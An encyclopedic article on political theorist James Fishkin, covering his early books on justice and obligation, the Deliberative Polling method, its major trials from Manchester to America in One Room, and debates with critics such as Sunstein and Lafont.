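# James Fishkin: from political theory at Yale and Cambridge to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab

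## Who is James Fishkin, and what did he do before Deliberative Polling?

James S. Fishkin (born 1948) is an American political scientist and political philosopher who teaches at Stanford University. He is best known for Deliberative Polling, which he proposed in 1988. In this method, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to study and discuss an issue, and then survey them again. According to *James S. Fishkin*, his profile page at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, he holds the Janet M. Peck Chair in International Communication and directs the university's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

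People who follow AI policy tend to know James Fishkin through Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab has worked with Meta on public deliberations and convened a forum on AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf), which DoorDash and Microsoft joined. Fishkin came to these projects late in his career, which he began by asking the much older question of what gives a government's decisions authority over the people who must live under them.

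His answer belongs to deliberative democracy, the view that political decisions gain legitimacy from citizens weighing reasons together, not from counting votes alone. In his encyclopedia entry *Deliberative Democracy*, Fishkin describes it as an attempt to combine political equality with deliberation. By political equality he means the equal consideration of everyone's views. Deliberation requires that people form those views through good-faith discussion, with good information and a balanced account of the competing arguments. It is easy to achieve one without the other. An opinion poll gives every answer the same weight however little thought went into it, while a panel of experts may deliberate very well but leave out nearly everyone.

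Ordinary polls are also affected by what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. One vote among millions almost never decides an election, so a busy person has little reason to read about pension finance. Deliberative democrats often respond by convening a mini-public, a small group of citizens who stand in for the whole public and deliberate on an issue. Each person has more influence in a discussion group of ten or fifteen, and so has more reason to do the reading. Organisers can invite a random sample of people to make the mini-public resemble the population.

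### Yale, Cambridge and Texas

Fishkin earned a B.A. magna cum laude at Yale in 1970, a doctorate in political science at Yale in 1975, and a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge in 1976, according to Stanford University's *James Fishkin*. Robert Dahl, the Yale theorist of democracy, reportedly supervised his Yale doctorate, but the evidence is thin. Academic Tree's *James S. Fishkin*, an entry in a user-edited database, lists Dahl as his supervisor, while Stanford's biography lists no supervisor. His Cambridge college was reportedly King's, though Stanford's biography doesn't mention that either.

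He went on to teach at Yale, where he was an associate professor of political science, according to Freeman's *Liberalism and the Objectivity of Ethics* (1987), a review of one of his books. By 1993 he held the Darrell K. Royal Regents Chair in Government, Law, and Philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin and chaired its Department of Government, according to Fitts's *Democracy and Deliberation* (1993), a review of Fishkin's book of the same name.

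In 2010, the political scientist Michael Neblo introduced a lecture by Fishkin at Ohio State's Mershon Center. Neblo said that Fishkin's ability to combine philosophy with political science had influenced him when he was a prospective graduate student.

Fishkin has been a Guggenheim Fellow, a fellow at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford and at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington, and a Visiting Fellow Commoner at Trinity College, Cambridge. He probably held all four positions before 2009, since the Berkman Klein Center's *James S. Fishkin*, an archived Harvard biography, lists them but not the book he published that year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2014, according to its profile *James Fishkin*.

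### The early books

In his first books, Fishkin joined the debate that John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* started in 1971 over which principles a liberal society should adopt. He was mostly a critic, and usually took principles that sound right and worked out what they would commit a person to.

*Tyranny and Legitimacy* (1979) defines a policy as tyrannical if it imposes severe deprivations on people when the government could have avoided them. Fishkin argued that virtually every principle then prominent in political theory would approve such a policy in some cases. Suppose 60 voters out of 100 back a plan that ruins the other 40, although another available plan would ruin nobody. Majority rule gives no ground for objecting. Adding up everyone's welfare may not help either, because large enough gains to the 60 could outweigh the losses of the 40. Freeman quotes Fishkin's later remark that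 under some conditions utilitarianism would justify slavery. Fishkin's targets were liberal and public-choice writers such as Rawls, Robert Nozick, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, so "virtually every principle" is a narrower claim than it seems. In the same year he and the historian Peter Laslett edited a volume of essays in political philosophy, and one review, *Philosophy, Politics and Society* (1980), covered both books.

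*The Limits of Obligation* (1982) moves from governments to individuals. Most people assume that morality cannot demand more than a certain level of sacrifice from anyone, a limit Fishkin called the cutoff for heroism. They also assume that much of what they do all day is up to them, an area he called the robust zone of indifference. He claimed that very small duties to strangers overwhelm both assumptions once there are enough strangers.

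The philosopher Peter Singer's argument about famine offered a strong premise, that we must prevent great harm unless doing so means sacrificing something of comparable moral importance, and a weaker one, that we must prevent it when doing so means sacrificing nothing morally significant. Fishkin found that even the weaker premise has a problem of accumulation. *Limits of Obligation* (2018), a Carnegie Mellon University course guide, has students work on this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that $10 keeps one refugee alive and that a donor would hardly miss it. She must give the $10. If there is a second refugee, she must give again, because she is almost exactly as well off as before. With 3,000 refugees within reach, she ends up owing $30,000, although no single step required more than $10.

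She may protest that she has already done a great deal. But the Golden Rule requires her to put herself in the place of the person who is hungry now, and her earlier gifts do nothing for that person. Strict impartiality, in a phrase of Fishkin's that Freeman quotes, "disconnects an agent's present obligation from his own past history of action." If she may stop at the 500th refugee, she may let someone die whom she could have saved for $10, which the weak premise forbids. If she may not stop, the cutoff for heroism disappears. Even if she were so rich that the money never hurt, small rescues could fill all her free time, and the zone of indifference would disappear. Fishkin eventually admitted that he had no defensible solution.

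In *Justice, Equal Opportunity and the Family*, Fishkin argued that commitment to any two of three convictions rules out the third, even under the best conditions. The first is merit, which means that the best-qualified candidate gets the job. The second is equality of life chances, which means roughly that nobody could predict where a newborn will end up from the parents' class or race. The third is the autonomy of the family, the freedom of parents to bring up their children as they see fit. Educated and wealthy parents pass on advantages, so if employers hire on merit and the state leaves parents alone, those parents' children will take more than their share of the good jobs. To even out the chances, the state has to interfere with upbringing or have employers hire on some basis other than qualifications.

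Rivera López (1996), in *¿Es el "trilema de Fishkin" un verdadeo trilema?*, replied that the three principles are incompatible only in extreme versions, which liberals have reasons to reject whether or not the principles conflict. This seems logically right, since a country can have fairly independent families, fairly meritocratic hiring and somewhat equal chances all at once. But moderate versions still involve a trade-off, because past some point more of one means less of another.

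If every attractive principle fails somewhere, a reader might conclude that moral claims are only a matter of taste. That would include the claim that a liberal state deserves anyone's support. *Beyond Subjective Morality* (1984) takes on this conclusion. Fishkin thought that people reach it by asking too much of morality in the first place, and about a third of the book consists of sketches of interviews in which he had people explain their own moral views. He identified six demands that people make of an "objective" moral position:

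- its basis is beyond rational question;
- its principles hold without exception;
- it settles every moral problem;
- a completely neutral observer could justify it;
- it agrees with every truly conscientious decision;
- it assigns obligations with strict impartiality.

The subjectivist argues that morality is arbitrary because an objective morality must meet one or more of these demands and no credible morality does. Philosophers usually dispute the second premise, but Fishkin accepted it and disputed the first. Under his "minimal objectivism," a moral judgment is objectively valid if the case for applying it to everyone rests on considerations that anyone should accept from an appropriately impartial perspective. Reasonable people will disagree about which perspective is appropriate, so Fishkin considered moral claims open to dispute but not arbitrary.

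In the same book, Fishkin proposed limiting the donor's burden by using strict impartiality to design institutions and asking individuals only to uphold the results. If 3,000 people each pay $10 into a fund, it can feed the 3,000 refugees without requiring a heroic sacrifice from anyone. But this depends on the other 2,999 donors paying, and in international famine relief, often no institution can make them.

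Freeman admired the book's ambition but did not accept its conclusion. He complained that minimal objectivism gives individuals almost no guidance beyond supporting just institutions. It also provides no basis for deciding between a follower of Rawls who says slavery is never permissible and a utilitarian who says it sometimes is. His most damaging point is that Fishkin never defends the distinction between morally reasonable and arbitrary views, on which his whole position depends.

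*The Dialogue of Justice* (1992) can be read as a response to this difficulty: citizens might be able to choose among reasonable standpoints where theory cannot. That would not satisfy a critic who wanted a proof. Fishkin's ideal in the book is a "self-reflective society," a political culture in which citizens decide their own fate through unconstrained dialogue, and he criticised liberal theories that fall short of it. He also recommended two practical measures. One was a voucher scheme that would let citizens organise representation for their interests. The other was the deliberative opinion poll, in which, as he then imagined it, ordinary citizens would explore the issues directly with candidates before an election. The idea of the poll was already four years old, so the book gave it a philosophical setting after the fact.

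### What he carried forward

Fishkin kept some of his earlier vocabulary when he changed subjects. In 1984 he described liberal theories of justice as resting on the equal consideration of relevant claims or interests, and his encyclopedia entry defines political equality as the equal consideration of views. He also gives much the sort of reason that minimal objectivism calls for when he explains why the conclusions a few hundred strangers reach over a weekend should matter to anyone else. In Salon's *Deliberative democracy* (2025), an interview, he said that other people should pay attention if the participants are representative of the country and change their views "for coherent reasons." He said there that he designed the method "to assess the will of the people," which he thinks persuasion and disinformation have made almost impossible to measure by ordinary means.

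Fishkin also kept using trilemmas. In a reply to the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who criticizes giving mini-publics the power to decide, he discusses a trilemma of democratic reform: political equality, mass participation and deliberation are hard to achieve together. He reaches a more hopeful conclusion than he did with any of his trilemmas in the 1980s. He calls his own solution elaborate and expensive, but says that only a lack of collective political will stands in its way.

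Rational ignorance also resembles the case of the refugees, although this is an interpretation and Fishkin does not make the comparison in the interview. The donor and the voter both reason that each single gift or vote is trivial, which leads the donor to find that she owes everything and the voter to find that he need not learn anything. Both go wrong by reasoning alone about a situation they share with millions, and the remedy in both cases is an institution that gives each person a manageable part.

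Avoiding tyranny, the concern of the 1979 book, is harder to build into a survey. *Deliberative Democracy* (2011), a blogger's notes on Fishkin's 1991 writing, describes a tension among deliberation, political equality and "non-tyranny," so he was still concerned with it in 1991. A good random sample helps with equality, and balanced materials and discussion help with deliberation. But 60 well-informed people out of 100 can still vote to ruin the other 40. A philosopher can only guess whether a weekend of talking with those 40 would make the majority less inclined to do so, but an experiment might show whether it does.

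## What did Fishkin propose in 1988, and how does a Deliberative Poll work?

The Deliberative Poll began as a plan for choosing presidential candidates. In August 1988 Fishkin proposed a national caucus in *The Atlantic Monthly*. Before the primaries, a random sample of citizens would meet and question the candidates, then state their preferences. Since 1968 the American parties had come to let primary voters choose their nominees. According to *Public Opinion*, a 1991 Time article on Fishkin, this gave an almost unbeatable advantage to the candidate who raised the most money. Fishkin hoped to keep the democracy of the primaries while giving some voters the first-hand knowledge of the candidates that party leaders once had.

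Fishkin developed the plan in *Democracy and Deliberation* (1991). As Fitts understood it, each party would have a national jury of randomly selected members, whose votes might overshadow the daily polls. Fitts pointed out that experts had no real part in the plan, so a candidate could talk about the budget without being challenged by anyone who understood budgets. Fishkin's later polls gave experts a large part, and most of those polls were about policies rather than candidates. In *The Voice of the People* (1995), he offered the method as a general remedy for opinion polling, which he called a "superficial form of mass democracy" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews).

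### What ordinary polls measure

In August 1995, Fishkin said in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'* that ordinary polls "model what the public is thinking when it is not thinking." The evidence for this goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that when researchers asked the same people the same question two years apart, a small group seemed to hold steady and a much larger group seemed to answer at random. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell add in *Considered Opinions* that on a typical issue about half of American respondents either don't know where the two main parties stand or put the Republicans to the left of the Democrats.

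Some scholars reply that this ignorance does little harm, because people may reach the right side of an issue by shortcuts, or their mistakes may cancel out in the total. A Deliberative Poll can test that reply. If it were true, a sample that spent a weekend learning about an issue would end with much the same overall opinion it started with.

In a 1930s lecture at Princeton, the polling pioneer George Gallup argued that newspapers and radio could carry the debate to everyone and polls could collect the public's verdict, as if the whole nation sat in one room at a New England town meeting. Fishkin (2001), in *Vers une démocratie délibérative*, answered that nobody in a room of millions has a reason to listen, which is again the problem of rational ignorance. He proposed bringing a few hundred people together in one room instead.

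Dominique Reynié, who translated that essay into French, called Fishkin a double of Gallup but doubted that his method would ever be as popular, because it can't predict anything. In a 1999 Australian poll, for example, support for becoming a republic rose by 16 points among the people who deliberated, but two weeks later the country voted no. Fishkin would not count this as a failure, since he was trying to find out what Australians would think if they knew more. But this means that election results can't be used to check his figures the way they can be used to check Gallup's.

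### The method, step by step

Robert Luskin, a political scientist at the University of Texas who had studied how much voters know, designed the first poll with Fishkin and the British survey researcher Roger Jowell. He is also the first author of most of the studies that measured the results. Fishkin asks that deliberation be well informed, balanced and in good faith. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, add that participants should judge a claim on its merits, whoever makes it, and consider every view held by a significant part of the population. Each step of the method is meant to bring a real conversation closer to these conditions or to make the result easier to trust.

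Researchers interview a random sample before inviting people to the event, so that they can compare those who come with those who stay at home. If they advertised for volunteers, they would mostly get people who already cared about the topic, and they could not measure the bias. However, someone who has just answered half an hour of questions about crime can guess what the weekend will be about, and may refuse for that reason.

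To persuade reluctant people to attend, the organisers telephone them, cover their travel and hotels, and offer them a fee. The fee is typically $75 to $200 a day, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling* (2009), an entry in a user-written encyclopedia. For one American event, the organisers hired someone to milk a participant's cow while she was away.

Those who accept receive a briefing document that sets out the main proposals with the arguments for and against each. An advisory board of people with opposing interests usually checks it. In Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* (2026), Fishkin explained that board members have to agree only that the document is balanced and accurate. The organisers also publish it so outsiders can check it for bias.

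At the event, organizers randomly assign participants to groups of roughly ten to twenty, so people discuss the issues with strangers who are unlike them, which they seldom do at home. A trained moderator draws out the shy, restrains the talkative and makes sure the group covers every major argument in the briefing. The groups then write questions for panels of experts and politicians who disagree with one another. Because the participants choose what to ask, no single expert can set the agenda, and a Labour voter can't easily ignore a Conservative panelist.

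There is some evidence that this balance matters. Before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, researchers also tested participants' knowledge when they arrived for the weekend. Fishkin and Luskin report that in the preceding weeks at home, supporters and opponents of the euro had mostly learned facts that suited their own side. During the weekend, each camp learned the facts it had been avoiding. This was a single poll, but few others have separated the effect of the event from the effect of anticipating it.

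At the end, participants answer the original questions again in private. Nobody has to defend a vote to the group, which should reduce the pressure to conform. Many polls also have a control group, a separate random sample that answers the questions at about the same time without deliberating. If a scandal or a crime wave changed people's minds during those weeks, the control group's answers would change too.

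Fishkin and Luskin conceded in 2005 that they did not know how much each part contributes, for example how the results would differ without moderators or with partisan magazines in place of the briefing document. Fishkin registered "Deliberative Polling" as a trademark, partly to control the quality of polls that use the name, so most of the evidence comes from events that include all the parts.

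### Why not a citizens' assembly?

A citizens' assembly is also a mini-public, but it usually meets for longer and agrees on joint recommendations. Fishkin's first objection is that the people who agree to take part are unrepresentative. He told Peace Magazine that the organisers of the French assembly on climate change sent 350,000 text messages and got 150 people who volunteered to spend six months on the subject. He thought they must be more interested in climate than the average French person.

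The figures exaggerate the contrast, because organisers who want 150 members stop at 150 however many people say yes. Most of the people first selected for a Deliberative Poll also don't take part. But it takes a weekend instead of six months, and the first interview records the opinions of those who don't attend.

He also objects to the joint recommendations. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, a study that Fishkin co-wrote, argue that people who must reach a decision together have a reason to join whichever side is ahead. In a Deliberative Poll, participants give only their individual opinions, and moderators discourage shows of hands. The drawback is that participants can only answer questions somebody else wrote, while an assembly can come up with its own proposals.

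### Manchester, 1994

The first Deliberative Poll took place in Manchester from 15 to 17 April 1994. Channel 4 broadcast the event, which was about rising crime. Interviewers had questioned 869 registered voters, 74% of those they approached, and 301 of those interviewed attended. The participants spent about five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and members of Parliament.

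Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell found statistically significant changes in the average answer on 35 of 52 questions. They concluded that participants wanted somewhat less harsh punishment than before. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%, and support for a suspect's right to silence under police questioning rose from 36% to 50%. Large majorities still wanted the death penalty for some crimes and a tougher life for prisoners.

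Averages also hide some changes of opinion. The average answer on the death penalty barely changed, but only 58% of participants gave exactly the same answer both times.

The authors suggest that participants changed their minds about prison because they learned how expensive it is and heard arguments that it may not work. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose by more than 30 percentage points, and someone who learns this while crime is rising has a reason to doubt that more imprisonment is the answer. The explanation is plausible, but the authors call it an impression and acknowledge that the design lacked a randomly assigned control group.

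### Austin, 1996

Fishkin first planned an American event for January 1992, but he could not raise the money. His second attempt, the National Issues Convention, took place in Austin in January 1996. He had hoped for 600 participants, and 459 came. Participedia's *1996 United States National Issues Convention Deliberative Poll* (2016) puts the cost at $3.5 million to $4 million. The public broadcaster PBS showed the participants questioning Vice President Al Gore and four Republican contenders, three of them by satellite. Bob Dole, who led the polls in Iowa, was not among the four. The event was the closest Fishkin had come to the caucus he had proposed in 1988, though the participants were there to discuss the economy, foreign policy and the family, not to pick a nominee.

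Some opinions changed a lot. Fishkin reports that support for a flat tax fell from 44% to 30%, and the share who thought foreign aid was at about the right level rose from 26% to 41%. In an interview that Participedia quotes, he said that people had changed "in dramatic and coherent ways."

Pollsters at the Pew Research Center were less impressed. *Volatility Still to Come in New Hampshire*, which Pew published a few weeks later, examined 81 questions that participants had answered twice. Opinion was essentially unchanged on 61. On 13 of the other 20, people had only become surer of a view they already held, so the balance of opinion shifted on just seven. Opposition to slowing the growth of Medicare spending, for instance, barely moved, from 56% to 55%. Pew concluded that the event was a tribute to ordinary polls, and that a good survey or a focus group could have found the weakness of the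 flat tax for much less money.

Given the count, "dramatic" was too strong, and Austin does look weak beside Manchester, where two-thirds of the answers changed. But Pew's strictest test misses large changes that leave the same side ahead, such as a rise in support for a policy from 51% to 80%, which a politician would want to know about. Fishkin and Luskin say that well over half of the policy questions in their polls up to 2005 showed significant change, so Austin was probably at the low end.

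### The Texas utilities

Eight Texas electric companies then used the method to plan their power supply, in cooperation with the state's Public Utility Commission, according to a synopsis from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. Environmental groups, consumer groups and advocates of alternative energy helped prepare the briefing materials, questionnaires and expert panels, and the commissioners themselves answered questions. About half of the respondents in the Corpus Christi poll were Hispanic, and some of its groups met in Spanish. These events were cheaper than the one in Austin because nobody had to fly across the country.

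Fishkin published figures for the first three. The share of customers willing to pay a dollar more a month for renewable energy rose from 56% to 90% at West Texas Utilities, from 58% to 81% at Central Power and Light, and from 52% to 84% at Southwestern Electric Power. Later accounts sometimes give 52% to 84% as the average for all eight companies, but in Fishkin's early table those numbers are for Southwestern alone. The question was about renewable energy in general, not only wind.

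In a less discussed result from the same table, the share of West Texas customers whose first choice for meeting demand was renewables fell from 71% to 35%, while the share who chose saving energy rose from 7% to 31%. The other two companies saw the same pattern. Participants had apparently discovered that using less electricity was an option, and they still wanted renewables too.

Fishkin credits the polls with helping to start the state's large investments in wind power. He reports that the companies followed the participants' recommendations, and he cites an Environmental Defense Fund press release congratulating them for it. The journalists Kate Galbraith and Asher Price, who had no part in the polls, also include them in their 2013 history of Texas wind power. In 1999 the state legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity. But Texas also has a great deal of windy land,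 developers could claim a federal tax credit, and the state later had new transmission lines built. The polls probably helped to make wind politically safe, but no one knows how many of the state's turbines were built because of them.

### Who came, and why did they change?

Within weeks of the Manchester poll, the pollster Robert Worcester objected that people who give up a weekend to talk about crime may be unusually interested in crime. The attendance figures lend his objection some support, since about a quarter of the people selected for Manchester attended, as did 36% of those selected for Austin.

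Fishkin replied with data from the first interviews. In Manchester, 21% of the full sample said they worried a lot about crime, as did 21% of those who came. Participants differed significantly from the other interviewees on only 14 of 102 questions. Most of those differences were small, though participants were 7 to 11 points more likely to know the answer to several factual questions. This is a good reply, but it can't account for people who refused the first interview. Luskin, Sood and colleagues accept that such samples underrepresent the young, the less educated and, above all, people with little interest in the topic.

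The political scientist Everett Ladd questioned what the changes meant. According to Participedia, he argued that participants may show the Hawthorne effect, behaving differently because they know they are being studied. Someone who has been flown to Austin and put on television may want to sound thoughtful. Pew made the related point that much of the change in Austin seemed to come from spending time with unfamiliar kinds of people rather than from the arguments. Later writers also cite Daniel Merkle's 1996 review of the convention, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, on the influence of group dynamics and personalities.

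A control group can't show whether participants changed their opinions to look good, because its members stay at home and nobody films them. Fishkin and Luskin rely instead on what people learned, since wanting to look good doesn't help anyone answer a factual question such as the size of the prison population. They found that the participants who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion. That makes learning a likely cause, though people who pay close attention to the experts may also be quick to notice which opinions sound respectable.

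Fishkin's disagreement with Pew is partly about words. He mixes the groups on purpose, so he would say the method had worked if a well-off participant thought differently about child care after two days with a struggling single mother.

### Do groups push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had a more general worry. Sunstein (2000) argued that discussion tends to make a group more extreme in whatever direction it already leaned, a pattern he called group polarization. One case in his *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* is a group that meets to discuss new gun control measures. If most members favour the measures at the start, the group will hear more arguments for them than against. Members who want the others' approval will also move toward the majority view. Both pressures increase the group's support for the measures, whether or not gun control is a good idea.

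Fishkin and Luskin answered that Sunstein's evidence came largely from mock juries, which have to reach a verdict. A Deliberative Poll requires no verdict, the moderator keeps the arguments balanced, and participants give their final answers in secret. In their early data, about half of the groups became more extreme. They add that Sunstein acknowledged that these data did not fit his law.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues later tested this on 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, and treated each group's discussion of each issue as one case, for 2,601 cases in all. A group whose average moves from 0.60 to 0.65 has polarized by 0.05, while one that moves from 0.60 to 0.55 has moderated and scores −0.05. They measured domination similarly, as movement of the group's average toward the opinions that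 its male, richer or better-educated members held at the start.

| Change in the group | Average score | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions become more alike (fall in standard deviation) | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Average moves toward the nearer extreme | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Average moves toward the advantaged members' starting view | −0.015 to 0.008, depending on the kind of advantage | 44.7% to 48.5% |

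These effects are tiny. In a group of twenty, four or five people moving 0.1 toward the middle would produce the average polarization score. The typical participant moved by about 0.2 on each issue, so the scores were not near zero simply because people kept their original views. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, and on each individual measure of advantage, the advantaged moved slightly further. A majority that talks with a minority may therefore become a little more sympathetic to it, although few of these polls covered policies as drastic as those in *Tyranny and Legitimacy*.

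This is strong evidence that Sunstein's pattern does not hold for all discussion, but weaker evidence that people moved in the right direction. According to the study, deliberation should bring people closer to the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and thought, but nobody can observe those opinions. On that account, a result near zero would be expected if outside influences had made people's starting opinions too extreme about as often as too moderate, which is an assumption. The study also compares Deliberative Polls only with one another, so it can't show whether the moderators, the secret answers or the random groups explain the result.

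Researchers outside Fishkin's circle have since studied the same problem. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) developed a way to measure persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomized experiment. As their title indicates, they found that groups can influence their members' opinions without polarizing them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change to the quality of the arguments people hear. It suggests that people take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, which can rearrange opinions within a group in ways that the usual polarization scores may miss.

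## What has Fishkin built and argued at Stanford?

Fishkin had moved from Texas to Stanford by about 2003. He founded the Center for Deliberative Democracy there that year, according to an unfinished Wikipedia entry, *Draft:Deliberative Democracy Lab*. He holds the Janet M. Peck Chair as a professor of communication. He is also a professor of political science "by courtesy," which means that the department recognises him as a member although his main post is in another one.

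He chaired the Department of Communication for several years. An old biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, written when his own centre was still new, lists him as chair, as did the Mershon Center in April 2010. Calvin University's announcement of a 2015 talk, *When the People Speak*, also lists him as chair, but speakers' biographies are often out of date.

### From centre to lab

On July 1, 2022, the centre moved from the Department of Communication to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) and became the Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to CDDRL's *Reforming Our Public Dialogue*, the move would help the lab meet a growing demand for Deliberative Polls. Fishkin remained director and became a senior fellow of the Freeman Spogli Institute. The political scientist Larry Diamond continued as a faculty collaborator.

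Alice Siu is the lab's associate director. Some descriptions call her co-director, but Stanford's pages don't. She earned all her degrees at Stanford: bachelor's degrees in economics and public policy, a master's in political science and a doctorate in communication. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's page *Alice Siu* describes her research as the study of what happens inside deliberation, including the effects of social class and the quality of the arguments. This fills a gap in the method, because surveys before and after a weekend can show that people changed their minds but not how the conversation went. She also advises governments and teaches a course whose students help organise and analyse Deliberative Polls.

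The number of polls has grown quickly, though the published counts don't quite match. In 2022, CDDRL reported over 100 polls in 34 countries, and Fishkin told Salon in June 2025 that there had been 160. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Our Team*, an undated page that was online in 2026, gives more than 150 in over 50 "countries and jurisdictions." That wording lets the lab count places such as Macau, so the number of countries has probably grown less than a comparison with 2022 suggests. The lab also says on the page that Fishkin's work "stimulated" the polls, which would include polls that other teams ran.

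### A holiday for deliberation

Even 160 polls reach only a tiny part of the public. Fitts had raised this problem in 1993, when Fishkin's plan was still a caucus for choosing presidential candidates. He thought the caucus would be a useful repair to the primaries but warned against making it a model for government. Turnout in American elections was already very low, and if only a random sample could take part meaningfully, everyone else might feel even less needed. Parties, which get people to vote, might also weaken, because a candidate nominated by a citizen jury would owe the party less.

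Fishkin's fullest answer is *Deliberation Day* (2004), which he wrote with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. They proposed a national holiday on which the government would pay every voter who wanted to deliberate. Voters would attend local meetings of about 500 people, run like Deliberative Polls. It would take 300,000 meetings for 150 million people to take part. At $75 each, the low end of what Deliberative Polls usually pay for a day, stipends alone would cost more than $11 billion. Fishkin now thinks holding the discussions online would remove much of the expense.

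The plan would answer Fitts's objection if nearly everyone came. If only a third of voters came, they would probably be the third who already cared about politics, and nobody could treat their conclusions as those of the whole country. Fishkin accepts this loss because he expects participants to benefit and opinion in the wider society to change. Fitts also doubted that a shortage of debate was the main problem with American politics. He blamed a system that divides power so much that voters can't hold any politician responsible for the results, and a holiday would not change this division.

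In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin set out his trilemma of democratic reform, in which familiar institutions achieve at most two of three goals: political equality, mass participation and deliberation. A referendum offers equality and mass participation, but rational ignorance works against deliberation. A public meeting open to anyone can produce good discussion but attracts an unrepresentative crowd. A Deliberative Poll combines equality with deliberation but leaves almost everyone out.

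### The lesson of Athens

Fishkin proposed a way out of the trilemma in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2018). He wants random samples to feed considered judgments into ordinary government, with Deliberation Day as the final stage. In an essay of the same title that expands on the book, Fishkin (2019) contrasts this with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view of democracy as a competition for votes. Schumpeter thought that parties manufacture the will of the people much as advertisers manufacture demand. Fishkin agrees that this happens, but he thinks the cause is that existing institutions give people so few chances to think.

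His main historical model is Athens in the fourth century BC. The Athenians had lost a long war with Sparta, partly because skilled speakers had talked the Assembly into bad decisions. When they restored their democracy, they kept the Assembly but surrounded it with bodies chosen by lot. A Council of 500 decided which proposals the Assembly could consider. A court of at least 500 citizens could punish a speaker for an illegal or unwise proposal. A third body, the *nomothetai*, heard a day of argument on each proposed law and could reject it. Fishkin points out that random selection would work in a much larger country, because the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on the size of the sample and very little on the size of the population.

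However, the Athenians drew lots among men who had volunteered, which is the kind of self-selection Fishkin objects to in the French climate assembly. He suggests that a strong sense of public duty made up for it, but also mentions complaints that the poor and the elderly dominated the juries.

### Why should anyone else follow the sample?

Fitts worried about how mini-publics would affect turnout, while Cristina Lafont objects on principle to giving them the power to decide, however well they represent the public. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), she argued that people outside a mini-public would have to defer blindly to its members. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she explains that deference is blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with information and time to think. Someone who votes for a candidate with similar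 values has such a reason. Someone who must accept a random sample's decision may trust its members to be careful and well informed, but still can't tell whether they will reach the decision he or she would have made.

In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, Fishkin (2020) answers Lafont with a case from Japan. In 2011 the government was considering a pension system in which workers would invest in individual accounts. In a Deliberative Poll, support fell from 69% to 29%, apparently because participants realised they would carry the risk themselves. (He later told Salon it fell to 35%.) They preferred to keep the existing pension and pay for it with a higher consumption tax, and the government eventually did much the same.

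Lafont would ask why a worker who still likes the individual accounts should accept this. Fishkin replies that the worker need not accept it blindly, because she can see why people changed their minds and judge the reason for herself. The government also has to follow some majority, and he thinks it should prefer the one that has thought about the question. He compares the choice to a jury that votes before and after the trial, where nobody would convict on the first vote.

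The jury comparison is a good argument against ordinary polls, but Lafont isn't defending them. The reply about reasons is more relevant, but it depends on the reasons reaching people at home. Fishkin himself describes the evidence on this as modest. Watching a Deliberative Poll on television can slightly raise viewers' confidence in their own political role, but does little to inform them or get them deliberating.

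He also argues that the objection applies to Lafont's own alternative, which relies heavily on every citizen's right to challenge laws in court, because very few citizens will ever bring a case. Besides, most Deliberative Polls only advise elected officials, who are free to ignore the results.

In South Korea, though, the government let a Deliberative Poll decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had taken office in 2017, and his party opposed nuclear power. The sample of nearly 500 people favoured finishing the reactors by 59.5% to 40.5%, and the government finished them. Citizens who had voted for Moon because of his party's position had good reason to expect the opposite decision, and they had no say in choosing the people who overruled that position. Lafont objects to exactly this. Fishkin would say that the participants had thought about the reactors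 far longer than most voters do. But he concedes that a mini-public is second best to the ideal, in which nearly everyone deliberates.

### America in One Room

From September 19 to 22, 2019, Fishkin's centre held an event near Dallas called America in One Room to test whether mass deliberation would make hostile parties more hostile. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its national panel, and all but three stayed to the end. It also recruited a control group of 844. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after these discussions, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

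In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats had started at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the others who took a side sided with their own party's extreme. By the end of the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat were closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the change was statistically significant relative to the control group.

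| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants must return home before applying to live in the US | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protections for immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
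| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

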